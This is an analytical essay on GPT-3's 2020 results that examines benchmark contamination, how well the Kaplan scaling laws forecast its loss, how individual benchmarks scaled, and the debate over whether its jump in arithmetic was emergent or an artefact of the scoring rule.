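GPT-3 may also have scored highly because it had seen the passages before. Brown and colleagues found that "a significant minority" of LAMBADA appeared to be in the training data, but their analysis suggested a negligible effect on accuracy. The earlier models had less overlap. Radford and colleagues found that only about one LAMBADA passage in 200 overlapped significantly with WebText, and GPT-2's accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9% when they excluded every passage with any overlap. Nvidia's researchers left a large collection of books out of Megatron-LM's training data because it overlapped with LAMBADA, leaving an overlap of at most 1.4%. Even if GPT-3 had memorised no passages, its two book collections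 may have given it an advantage on a test that shares material with books.

### "Not the path forward"

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) judged scaling "not the path forward" in *Experience Grounds Language*, whose first version is dated 21 April 2020, a few weeks before GPT-3. Brown and colleagues quoted the phrase to disagree with it, and on its own it looks like a benchmark forecast that failed within six weeks.

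Bisk and colleagues mainly argue that people understand language through shared experience of the physical world and of each other, which text alone can't supply. They describe five "world scopes" from which a system could learn: a fixed collection of texts, the whole internet, perception, physical action and social interaction. One of their test questions is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A system may learn from text that oranges and baseballs both roll, but they think it would have to handle the objects to learn that an orange is like a baseball in some ways and a banana in others. Synced's *New Study Tracks NLP Development and Direction Through a ‘World Scope’* (2020), a news report on the paper's first version, covers this argument at length and doesn't mention LAMBADA.

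They chose a poor example, LAMBADA, to illustrate diminishing returns. Their revised version of November 2020 describes GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG as performing "within a few points of each other" despite large differences in size. This is true only if GPT-2 is scored with the stop-word filter and the other two are scored without it. Without the filter, GPT-2 is 15 points behind Turing-NLG. Much of the apparent plateau came from differences in how the companies ran the test, and the rest reflected the small gain from the last doubling in model size.

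In their revised passage on LAMBADA, Bisk and colleagues call GPT-3's 8-point gain "impressive but still leaving 25% unsolved". The 25% refers to the zero-shot score; the few-shot score leaves less than 14% unsolved. Bisk and colleagues now accept that more scaling "will yield further gains", but add that the slope is "quickly decreasing". The slope had just risen, from 1.4 points per doubling between Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG to 2.4 between Turing-NLG and GPT-3. They are right that the gains had shrunk over a longer range, since the smallest Megatron-LM models had improved by almost 6 points per doubling. But a percentage score has to flatten as it approaches 100, so this would happen even if scaling were still working well.

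Their broader argument doesn't depend on these numbers, because a model could correctly guess the last word of every LAMBADA passage and still lack whatever people learn by handling oranges. GPT-3 did undermine the more specific claim that scaling had stopped improving results on this test, and the Megatron-LM scores had already given reason to doubt it in April.

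## What the 2020 scaling laws predicted

A forecaster in May 2020 had only a handful of scores per task to extrapolate from, but far more measurements of the loss. In a paper published on 23 January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted formulas to the results, and anyone could extend these to a model of GPT-3's size.

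### Three power laws

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found one for each of the three things that a developer can increase:

```
loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ parameters)^0.076
loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ tokens of training text)^0.095
loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ training compute in petaflop/s-days)^0.050
```

Each formula holds only when nothing else is in short supply. The first applies to models trained on ample text until further training stops helping. The second applies to large models trained on a limited amount of text. The third assumes the developer picked the best model size for the compute. The parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, but these make up a small share of a large model's parameters.

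The big constants depend on how software splits text into tokens, so they have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how much the loss falls as scale increases. The exponent for parameters is 0.076, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 16%. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters, whereas with an exponent of 1 it would take only twice as many. The gains are small but steady, since every doubling lowers the loss by the same percentage.

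The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. This made extrapolation easier, because a forecaster didn't need to know how OpenAI would arrange the parameters of a larger model.

Kaplan and colleagues also used the laws to calculate that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about five times as large but train it on only about twice as much text. They recommended stopping training while the loss was still about 10% above its converged value. The usual practice was to train until the loss was within about 2% of that value, but their formulas imply that a model 2.7 times as large could reach the same loss with 65% less compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

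Brown and colleagues cite this analysis as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. Training their 2.7-billion-parameter model took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days of compute, about as much as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model with 355 million parameters. The scaling laws therefore helped determine GPT-3's size and how much data it was trained on, as well as how well it would predict text.

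### From 1.5 to 175 billion parameters

The size law gives a simple forecast for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3:

(1.5 ÷ 175)^0.076 ≈ 0.70

Under the scaling law, the loss should fall by about 30%, from 2.30 for GPT-2 to 1.60 for GPT-3. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 10% and 20% for the correct next token (geometric averages over many tokens), so GPT-3 would typically give the correct token twice the probability that GPT-2 did.

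That forecast assumes unlimited text and training, but GPT-3 had limited amounts of both. Kaplan and colleagues also published formulas that combine model size with the amount of text or the number of training steps. The table shows the results of applying four of their formulas to GPT-3. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, which is about 94,000 steps, and used about 3,650 petaflop/s-days of compute.

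| Formula of January 2020 | Assumptions | Predicted loss for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion parameters, unlimited text, trained to convergence | 1.60 |
| Size and text | The same, but with 300 billion tokens of text | 1.66 |
| Size and steps | 175 billion parameters, about 94,000 steps, unlimited text | 1.77 |
| Compute | About 3,650 petaflop/s-days, spent efficiently | 1.76 |

The last two rows are the fairest forecasts because they allow for GPT-3's training having stopped well short of convergence. Both predict a loss about 23% below the 2.30 predicted for GPT-2, although one uses model size and training steps and the other uses only total compute.

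### The test

Brown and colleagues' finding that the loss stayed close to a power law for two further orders of magnitude rests on the training curves of their eight models and of six extra-small ones, which went down to 100,000 parameters. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, give the formula fitted to these results:

loss = (3.47 × 10⁸ ÷ compute)^0.048 ≈ 2.57 × compute^−0.048

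The January formula can be compared with one fitted later to the GPT-3 models, which isn't a forecast. The exponent was 0.050 in January and 0.048 in the later fit. At GPT-3's compute, the January formula predicted a loss of 1.76, and the later one gives 1.73.

Part of this closeness is luck. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss on held-out text from an enlarged WebText, while Brown and colleagues used held-out text from their more varied training mix, so there was no reason to expect the two losses to match exactly. The small exponent also makes errors look small. A 2% gap in loss corresponds to a gap of about 40 to 50% in compute, so the forecast is less accurate as an estimate of the compute needed to reach a given loss.

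Even so, the forecast could have failed. Kaplan and colleagues had published two trends for compute. The simpler one, taken directly from runs with a fixed batch size, had an exponent of 0.057 and would have predicted a loss of about 1.61 for GPT-3, which is clearly too low. They had recommended the other trend for predictions in January, so nobody chose it after seeing GPT-3's results. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that, for such laws generally, the fitted relation between loss and compute varies with the range of compute and the training runs included.

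The formulas also gave a specific reason to expect trouble near GPT-3's scale, because they contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days. Kaplan and colleagues advised adding text slowly, but their law for text implies that models will eventually overfit unless the text grows faster. Beyond that level of compute, where the loss is about 1.7, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the text law allows. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that this crossing point might mark the entropy of language, the unpredictability that remains for even a perfect model. In that case the curve would level off at or before 1.7, very close to GPT-3's expected loss. They also calculated that if a shortage of text had set in early, the loss would have fallen with an exponent of only 0.03. A hundredfold increase in compute would then have lowered the loss by 13% instead of 21%.

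*Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forecasting post by Lanrian, gives the best explanation for the conflict. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer passes through their training text, and the compute law reflects this improvement. But a model can't learn from text without reading it at least once, so the improvement has to end. The post puts the crossing point at around a trillion parameters, well above GPT-3's size.

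Training could also have gone wrong. Larger models need a lower learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for choosing it but warned that the rule breaks down above 10 billion parameters. For GPT-3's 175 billion, it gives a negative learning rate, which is unusable.

The Gopher models, built later by the AI company DeepMind, show how such a trend can fail. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that their loss fell along an approximate power law from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but that the largest model "noticeably deviates" from it. The law still held for a collection of books, but the largest model was far off the trend on summaries and many other kinds of text. Either it had trained too little for its size or the trend no longer held at that scale.

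GPT-3 fit the predicted trend less closely on text from outside its training mix. Brown and colleagues had to drop most of the standard collections because the training data contained them, but they kept the Penn Treebank, which predates the modern internet. GPT-3 lowered the record perplexity on it from GPT-2's 35.8 to 20.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss fell from 3.58 to 3.02, or about 16%. Kaplan and colleagues had found nearly the same exponent on other kinds of text as on WebText, which suggested a drop closer to 23%. The standard version of the Penn Treebank replaces rare words with a placeholder that hardly ever appears on the web, which may explain part of the shortfall. The forecast succeeded for text like GPT-3's training data and should not be extended to all text.

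### What the laws left out

None of the formulas predicts a score on a task, so Kaplan and colleagues warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". To predict accuracy, a forecaster would also have needed a curve relating it to loss. Lanrian later plotted the benchmark scores of the eight GPT-3 models against their loss and found that the largest model was roughly in line with the smaller ones, apart from a few tasks. But Brown and colleagues only published those scores in May, so nobody could have drawn this curve from the January paper.

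Kaplan and colleagues came closest to studying in-context learning when they measured the loss separately at each position in their models' 1,024-token context. Later tokens are easier to predict than the first because the model can use the topic, the style and any names that have already appeared. They found that the loss falls as a power law in position. Because it falls faster for larger models, they suggested that these models need less preceding text to pick up a pattern.

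Two comparisons support the idea that a large transformer's advantage comes partly from how it uses the text it has already processed. An older design, the LSTM, predicted early tokens as well as transformers of the same size but predicted later ones less well. And when Kaplan and colleagues trained modestly sized transformers on stretches of 8 tokens, these predicted the earliest tokens better than the largest models trained on longer stretches, because all their capacity went to predicting those tokens.

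A few-shot prompt is also preceding text, so a reader could have inferred that if larger models make better use of earlier text, they should probably make better use of worked examples. That inference gets the direction right. When Brown and colleagues later plotted accuracy against the number of examples for a task of removing random symbols from a word, the curves were steeper for larger models.

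The measurements support little more than that, because loss by position averages over every way in which earlier text can help, and most of these have nothing to do with demonstrations. A model that uses an earlier mention of a character called Alice will predict later tokens in the story better, but it may still be unable to infer a translation task from three word pairs. Ordinary web pages contain few lists of solved exercises, so how well a model uses them would have almost no effect on the average loss.

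### Corrections since 2020

The advice about data turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained models from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, each with four different amounts of text, to find the best combination for each level of compute. They found that model size and text should each grow as compute to the power of 0.50. With 100 times as much compute, the model should be 10 times as large and trained on 10 times as much text. The advice of January 2020 implies a model about 29 times as large and only about 3.5 times as much text.

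By the newer rule, GPT-3 was far too large for the 300 billion tokens it was trained on. One of the formulas that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted implies that a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, would have matched GPT-3's loss with a third of the compute. Brown and colleagues had already chosen a smaller model than the roughly 500 billion parameters the older rule would have recommended for their compute, but the newer rule favored a much smaller model trained on more data.

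*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian and colleagues, 2024) traced the disagreement to three details of Kaplan and colleagues' method, which left out the computation in a model's last layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and did not tune the training settings separately for each scale. After correcting all three, Porian and colleagues got results close to those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

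These corrections barely affect the conclusion that the January curve predicted GPT-3's loss. The forecast assumed a particular way of training, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 in much the same way as the models behind the forecast. The later work does refute the claim that the curve showed the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute. A better-informed developer could have achieved a lower loss than GPT-3's with the same compute.

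Newer laws also correct the form of the equations. The formulas of January 2020 let the loss fall towards zero, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that this was impossible. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) has a floor for the loss that no model can get below and a ceiling for a model that has learned nothing. Where a model falls between them depends on the sum of three terms:

a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

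N is the number of parameters, T the number of tokens processed in training and D the number of distinct tokens available. The first term is the loss added when the model is too small, the second the loss added when it is trained too little, and the third the loss added when a large model overfits because it has too little distinct text. GPT-3 processed fewer tokens than its dataset contained, so its weakness would appear mainly in the second term.

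A floor would matter for extrapolating far beyond GPT-3, but it was not visible in 2020. Henighan and colleagues could estimate one for images and video, but wrote that even GPT-3's data gave no meaningful estimate for language. A plain power law was good enough over the range that mattered for the forecast. Researchers still use such laws for models of this type. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that both the lowest loss and the best model size follow approximate power laws in compute.

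Why the curves are so regular is less settled. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, notes that a scaling law may summarise results without giving a complete causal mechanism.

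## Which tasks improved steadily and which did not

The loss of the eight GPT-3 models followed one smooth curve, but their scores on individual tests did not. Brown and colleagues published an average over 42 tests, which hides the differences between tests. On that average, zero-shot accuracy rises steadily with model size and few-shot accuracy rises faster, which they took as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning. They warned against reading much into the average, and the mix of tests in it is another reason for caution. Their appendix lists ten kinds of arithmetic, five word puzzles and fewer than 30 other accuracy tests, so the 42 must include most of the arithmetic tests and word puzzles. Arithmetic scores rose sharply between the two largest models. If every test counts equally, arithmetic alone added at least seven points to the average between those two models.

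The table shows few-shot results for five measures, in per cent. The news column gives human readers' accuracy at telling model-written articles from human-written ones, so a lower number means a more convincing model.

| Parameters | TriviaQA | Winogrande | Spotting machine-written news | RTE | ANLI, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Guessing) | near 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| 125M | 7.0 | 51.3 | 76 | 52.3 | 32.1 |
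| 350M | 16.3 | 52.6 | 61 | 48.4 | 32.5 |
| 760M | 26.5 | 57.5 | 68 | 46.9 | 30.9 |
| 1.3B | 32.1 | 59.1 | 62 | 50.9 | 32.5 |
| 2.7B | 42.3 | 62.6 | 62 | 56.3 | 33.5 |
| 6.7B | 51.6 | 67.4 | 60 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 13B | 57.5 | 70.0 | 55 | 60.6 | 33.3 |
| 175B | 71.2 | 77.7 | 52 | 72.9 | 36.8 |

### Steady gains

TriviaQA consists of quiz questions like "Which planet has a moon called Titan?" GPT-3 had to answer using only what its parameters had retained. It scored 71.2%, while a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents scored 68.0%. Brown and colleagues suggest that a larger model absorbs more facts, which would explain why the score rises with each increase in model size.

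The last row also makes the improvement on TriviaQA look more sudden than it was. OpenAI trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a gap of about 3.75 doublings. Across that gap, accuracy without examples in the prompt rose from 41.8% to 64.3%. That gain of 22.5 points amounts to 6.0 points per doubling, close to the 5.6 points per doubling among the smaller models.

In Winogrande, the model has to work out which of two things a sentence refers to. An item might be "The vase did not fit in the box because the ___ was too small", with "vase" and "box" as the options. The test's makers selected items that are hard for language models, and people score 94%. GPT-3's score rose with each increase in model size, by about 2.8 points per doubling up to 13 billion parameters and 2.1 points per doubling after that.

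For the news test, Brown and colleagues gave each model three real articles as examples, then the title and subtitle of a fourth, and had it write about 200 words. Around 80 Americans per model read a mix of real and generated articles and rated each one on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". Leaving out the "I don't know" answers, they judged correctly 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% with the largest, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy generally fell as the models got larger, though it rose at 760 million parameters. With articles of about 500 words, accuracy for the largest model was again 52%. The test can show little further progress, because accuracy is already close to chance.

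### Late gains and no gain

RTE and ANLI both test whether a model can tell if one text follows from another. For example, "Leipzig has a zoo" follows from "The zoo in Leipzig has opened a new elephant house". The answer in RTE is yes or no. ANLI has a third option for statements that may or may not be true, and people wrote its questions over three rounds, trying to find ones that language models would get wrong.

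Brown and colleagues write that only the largest model did convincingly better than random on RTE, but their scores suggest that the next largest, with 13 billion parameters, did too. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 62.8%, just below the largest model's 63.5%. The larger gain from the last increase in size appears when the prompt includes examples, which raised the largest model's score to 72.9%.

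On ANLI, every smaller model scored close to 33%, the score for guessing. The largest model reached 40.2% in round 3, up from 34.5% at 13 billion parameters, which closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best fine-tuned system. In round 2, however, it scored only 34.0%, barely better than guessing.

WiC, short for "word in context", tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "She sat on the bank of the river" and "He put the money in the bank". GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about the same as random guessing. BERT-Large, a much smaller language model from 2018, scored 69.6% after fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues tried several wordings of the prompt, but none worked well. They noticed that GPT-3's weak results were often on tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, such as WiC, RTE and ANLI. A forecaster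 with only the loss curve would have had no reason to expect weak results on these tasks in particular.

### Two readings of the same plots

The appendix to the GPT-3 paper plots every test against model size, and readers soon disagreed about what the plots showed. In the comments under his post, nostalgebraist accepted that the average was rising slowly and steadily, but he thought it hid how poorly few-shot prompting scaled on many tests. He described WiC, ANLI, OpenBookQA, MultiRC, ReCoRD, PIQA and most of the reading comprehension tests as "mostly flat by the 175B point", and thought further scaling was unlikely to close the gap to fine-tuned models on them. He thought the scores on others, such as BoolQ, CB and WSC, were too noisy to show whether size helped much.

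A commenter called dxu replied that a flat curve might mean the transformer design is unsuited to the task, or it might mean the task needs more parameters than anyone had yet tried, and that the score would rise sharply once a model had enough. To support the second explanation, dxu listed tests where this seemed to have happened already: BoolQ, CB, RTE, WSC, SQuAD 2.0, round 3 of ANLI, arithmetic and one of the word puzzles. nostalgebraist wrote that he had thought the point fair until he looked at the plots again and found the jumps "not distinguishable from noise".

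The scores allow a check on both lists, leaving aside arithmetic and the word puzzle. Two of dxu's jumps hold up well:

- **ANLI, round 3.** Brown and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 1.2 points for each score. The gain of 5.7 points at the last step is more than three times the expected error in the difference between two such scores.
- **RTE.** The scores correspond to a set of 277 questions, which gives an error of about 4 points in the difference between two models. The gain was 12.3 points. However, dxu described "very regular improvement" from about 2.6 billion parameters, and the few-shot score actually fell to 49.5% at 6.7 billion before it rose.

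The other four are much weaker evidence. In CB, the model judges whether a speaker is committed to a claim mentioned in passing. The score rose from 66.1% to 82.1% at the last step, but that is only nine more correct answers, since the test set evidently had 56 questions (all the CB scores are multiples of 1/56). The expected error in the difference is about 8 points, half the size of the gain.

The few-shot score on WSC, a version of the Winograd pronoun test, climbed from 49.0% at 1.3 billion parameters to 75.0% for the second-largest model, then stayed at 75.0% for the largest. Brown and colleagues used the same random set of examples for every WSC question instead of drawing a new set each time, so one lucky or unlucky draw could shift a model's whole score.

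BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, does show the plateau dxu saw. Accuracy was 70.3%, 70.0% and 70.2% at 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, then 77.5% at 175 billion. But a straight line from the 350-million-parameter model to the 13-billion one, extended to GPT-3's size, gives 77.1%, almost exactly the actual score. The plateau looks like a pause after an unusually large gain at 2.7 billion. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, dxu placed the jump at 1.3 billion parameters, well below GPT-3's 175 billion.

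Even the two solid cases don't show that the change was sudden. On round 3 of ANLI, the gain comes to about 1.5 points per doubling of model size. If it was spread evenly over the gap in size, a model with 26 billion parameters would have scored about 36%, too close to the 13-billion-parameter model's 34.5% to tell the two apart. The earlier slope was roughly zero, so something changed after 13 billion parameters, but the data fit a gradual rise as well as a sudden jump.

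The list of flat tests has problems too. The next table shows roughly how much larger than GPT-3 a model would have to be to match the fine-tuned record of the time, if scores continued along a straight line through those of the two largest models. The estimates are rough because scores usually flatten as they approach 100%, but they can be used to distinguish a slow gain from no gain.

| Test | What it asks | 13B | 175B | Fine-tuned record | Size needed, relative to GPT-3 |
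|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Common-sense questions about physical objects | 79.9 | 82.3 | 79.4 | Already ahead |
| Winogrande | Which thing a sentence refers to | 70.0 | 77.7 | 84.6 | 10 times |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 70.2 | 77.5 | 91.0 | 120 times |
| MultiRC | Questions with several correct answers | 25.0 | 32.5 | 62.3 | 30,000 times |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science questions | 60.8 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 200,000 times |
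| QuAC | Questions in a dialogue about a text | 40.9 | 44.3 | 74.4 | 10 billion times |
| ReCoRD | Filling in a name missing from a news story | 88.9 | 89.0 | 92.5 | No realistic size |

PIQA doesn't belong on nostalgebraist's list, because GPT-3 had already beaten the best fine-tuned score, although Brown and colleagues flagged the result because some of the test may have been in the training data. Scores on MultiRC and OpenBookQA were still rising. ReCoRD was flat, but within a few points of the best fine-tuned score. His practical conclusion is better supported than his description of the curves. Judging by the recent slope, building a larger GPT-3 would not be enough to catch up with fine-tuning on QuAC, MultiRC and OpenBookQA.

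dxu disputed that last condition, and the plots can't settle the question. A score that has stayed at chance for eight model sizes may rise at the ninth or never rise, and before GPT-3 the ANLI and WiC curves would have looked the same.

### Extrapolating from the loss

Lukas Finnveden, who posts as Lanrian, made a more systematic attempt in December 2020. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projected the scores of larger models from how test scores varied with loss across the eight GPT-3 models.

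He first put the tests on a common scale that runs from random guessing to a perfect score:

share of the possible gain = (score − score from guessing) ÷ (100 − score from guessing)

On this scale, GPT-3's 77.7% on Winogrande becomes 55%, and its 40.2% on round 3 of ANLI becomes 10%. Its raw ANLI score is about half its Winogrande score but only slightly above chance. Finnveden then plotted each model's score on this scale against its loss. Scores on most tests improved smoothly and at similar rates as the loss fell, though arithmetic was among the exceptions. Extending the curve to the loss that the scaling laws predict for a larger model gives a projection of that model's score.

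A projection like this assumes that the loss will keep falling as predicted and that the relation between loss and score will keep its shape outside the range of the eight models. The second assumption is reasonable for Winogrande, where scores rise throughout the range. It is almost no use for WiC, where scores stay at chance and so give no information about when they will rise.

Plotting scores against loss has one practical advantage over plotting them against compute. The correction by Hoffmann and colleagues lowered the compute needed to reach a given loss, but the curve linking score to loss can stay as it was. A commenter on Finnveden's 2022 follow-up, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, estimated by eye that performance which would have taken 10²⁷ operations under the older laws would now take 10²⁵. If that is right, the date and cost of reaching a given score change a great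 deal.

Later work supports the idea that broad averages are predictable. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 36 model sizes from 11 model designs, over five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall performance on two large test collections, BIG-Bench and MMLU, rose fairly smoothly with scale and fit an S-curve, which is nearly flat close to guessing, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top. Individual tests could follow the same shape, with ANLI at the bottom of its curve in 2020, Winogrande in the middle and ReCoRD close to the top. Some of the flat results and late gains would then be different parts of the same kind of curve. But this explanation is easier to give once the results are known, and a forecaster can't use it to predict where the steep part of a particular test's curve begins.

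### WiC and ANLI after GPT-3

Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion parameters, got about half the ANLI questions right in each round with examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. That roughly matched the fine-tuned records in the GPT-3 paper for rounds 2 and 3 (50.7% and 48.3%) but was far below the 73.8% for round 1. GPT-3's small gain on round 3 was therefore the start of a real improvement, as dxu thought, and the gap with fine-tuned models was easier to close than nostalgebraist expected.

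PaLM scored a little over 60% on WiC, which is clearly better than guessing, so a transformer prompted with examples could do the task to some extent. This fits dxu's suggestion that some tasks need more scale than GPT-3 had, but PaLM also trained on more than twice as much text, so its size may not be the whole explanation. PaLM still scored below the 69.6% that BERT-Large had reached through fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of PaLM's parameters, so nostalgebraist's prediction of a lasting gap had held up so far on this test.

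GPT-3's score on WiC may have understated its ability. Another commenter on nostalgebraist's post reported that a user, Matt Brockman, had closed half the gap by rewriting the prompt. If the gap means the distance to the fine-tuned record of 76.1%, that would put GPT-3 at about 63%, close to PaLM. A comment is weak evidence, especially as Brown and colleagues had tried several wordings without success. But if the report is correct, the flat line for WiC partly reflected how well the prompts were worded, and extrapolating from it would have misled a forecaster about the model's ability.

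## Whether the jump in arithmetic comes from the scoring rule

The 13-billion-parameter model and GPT-3 differ more in arithmetic than in anything else Brown and colleagues tested. Eight of the ten arithmetic tests covered addition and subtraction, each with two-, three-, four- and five-digit numbers. The other two covered two-digit multiplication and one-digit problems with two operations, such as 9*(7+5). Each test had 2,000 random problems, phrased as questions like "What is 48 plus 76?", and the few-shot prompt contained 50 solved examples. Only exactly correct answers counted, so an answer with one wrong digit scored the same as a completely wrong one.

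With examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, 98.9% on two-digit subtraction, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. It still got most harder problems wrong, scoring 25 to 26% on addition and subtraction with four digits, 9 to 10% with five, 29.2% on multiplication and 21.3% on problems with two operations.

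Part of this gap may come from the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model got 73.0% of two-digit additions right with one solved example and 55.5% with 50, while GPT-3's score barely changed.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers. They searched the training data for their three-digit problems, written in symbols or with the words "plus" and "minus", and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 got about 1,600 of the additions right, so 17 matches can't explain its score. The search would have missed sums laid out in columns, but GPT-3's mistakes also suggest it was calculating, since it often failed to carry a 1. Memorisation is harder to rule out for two-digit addition, which has only 10,000 possible problems and wasn't part of the search.

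### The metric objection

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) use arithmetic as one of their main examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores on such a task stay near chance up to some model size and then rise well above it, so nobody could predict the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in the GPT-3 series at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion.

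In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation. They argued that a model can improve steadily while the scoring rule makes the improvement look sudden. Their argument has five steps:

1. A model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters grows. They use a power law as an illustration, but any smooth curve would do.
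2. The probability of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. An exact match requires every token in the answer to be right. If errors are independent, the probability of this is the probability for one token, multiplied by itself once for each token in the answer.
4. For a long answer, this product stays close to zero until the probability for each token is fairly high, and then climbs quickly.
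5. A small test hides the low part of the curve. A model that is right once in 10,000 attempts will almost always score zero on 100 questions.

With N parameters, L tokens in the answer, and fitted constants c and α (α is negative), the formula is:

```
accuracy = (probability of one correct token)^L = exp(−L × (N ÷ c)^α)
```

Suppose an answer has three digits and the model produces them one at a time. To get 10% of answers completely right, it must get about 46% of digits right, because 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 is about 0.10. To get 80% of answers right, it needs about 93%. An eightfold rise in the score therefore requires about twice the accuracy per digit.

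The table applies this calculation to the few-shot scores on three-digit addition.

| Parameters | Answers exactly right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.15% | 11% |
| 350M | 0.45% | 17% |
| 760M | 0.30% | 14% |
| 1.3B | 0.55% | 18% |
| 2.7B | 0.75% | 20% |
| 6.7B | 0.90% | 21% |
| 13B | 8.4% | 44% |
| 175B | 80.2% | 93% |

The conversion makes the last step look much less dramatic. Accuracy per digit rises from 44% to 93% while the model grows more than thirteenfold, which is fast but not obviously a break. The whole curve still isn't smooth, because accuracy per digit rises only from 17% to 21% over the four doublings in size up to 6.7 billion parameters, then jumps to 44% between 6.7 and 13 billion. If there is a sudden change, it comes before 13 billion parameters, where the raw scores are still low.

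### Tokens and errors that go together

The figures per digit are rough, partly because about half of all sums of two random numbers below 1,000 have four digits. Using four digits in the calculation raises the last two figures to about 54% and 95%, which makes little difference.

Tokenisation matters more, because the formula counts tokens and GPT-3's vocabulary has single tokens for many two- and three-digit numbers. If "742" is one token, the model produces the whole answer in one prediction, so exact-match accuracy equals per-token accuracy. For such answers, the third and fourth steps of the argument explain none of the jump.

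Errors are also not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If half of all three-digit sums need no carry, a model that solves those and produces random digits for the rest gets 50% of answers right. The formula then implies that it gets 79% of digits right, but the true figure is about 55% because its wrong digits are concentrated in the same problems. GPT-3's trouble with carrying suggests that its errors also clustered to some extent. A model that learned to carry could improve abruptly on a whole class of problems, and scoring digits instead of whole answers would not remove that jump.

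### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on models from OpenAI's API, which then offered four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They describe these as the InstructGPT/GPT-3 family (InstructGPT is GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions). The models did two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with two solved examples in the prompt.

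Exact-match scores on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar pattern, staying low and then rising sharply as models grew. Schaeffer and colleagues then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size. When the researchers generated more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance by exact match. Accuracy also fell with answer length, roughly as the formula predicts.

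This is good evidence that the smaller models had some of the ability, and that a score near zero had hidden it. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth throughout. The API had no 13-billion-parameter model, so the two largest models were almost five doublings apart in size. A sharp bend within that gap, like the one in the table, would not show up in four points. The experiment also left out three-digit addition, the example that others used most often.

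"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined claims of emergence across BIG-Bench and found that more than 92% involved one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. Multiple-choice scoring can create a jump even though the answer is a single choice, because a model gets no credit until the right option becomes its most probable one. The researchers also produced jumps deliberately. A series of small image-recognition networks improved gradually at recognising handwritten digits, but appeared to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right.

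*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* says in its limitations section that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer, its lead author, went further in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, but the evidence supports the paper's more cautious claim.

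### Whole answers and loss thresholds

One reply is that exact match is the right rule for arithmetic. Someone adding up a bill has little use for an answer with three correct digits out of four, especially if the wrong digit is the first. Edit distance gives an error of one the same score as an error of thousands if each changes one token. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and that people's judgements might have thresholds too. For a user, GPT-3 went from almost useless to fairly reliable at three-digit addition, regardless of how the probability of each token changed.

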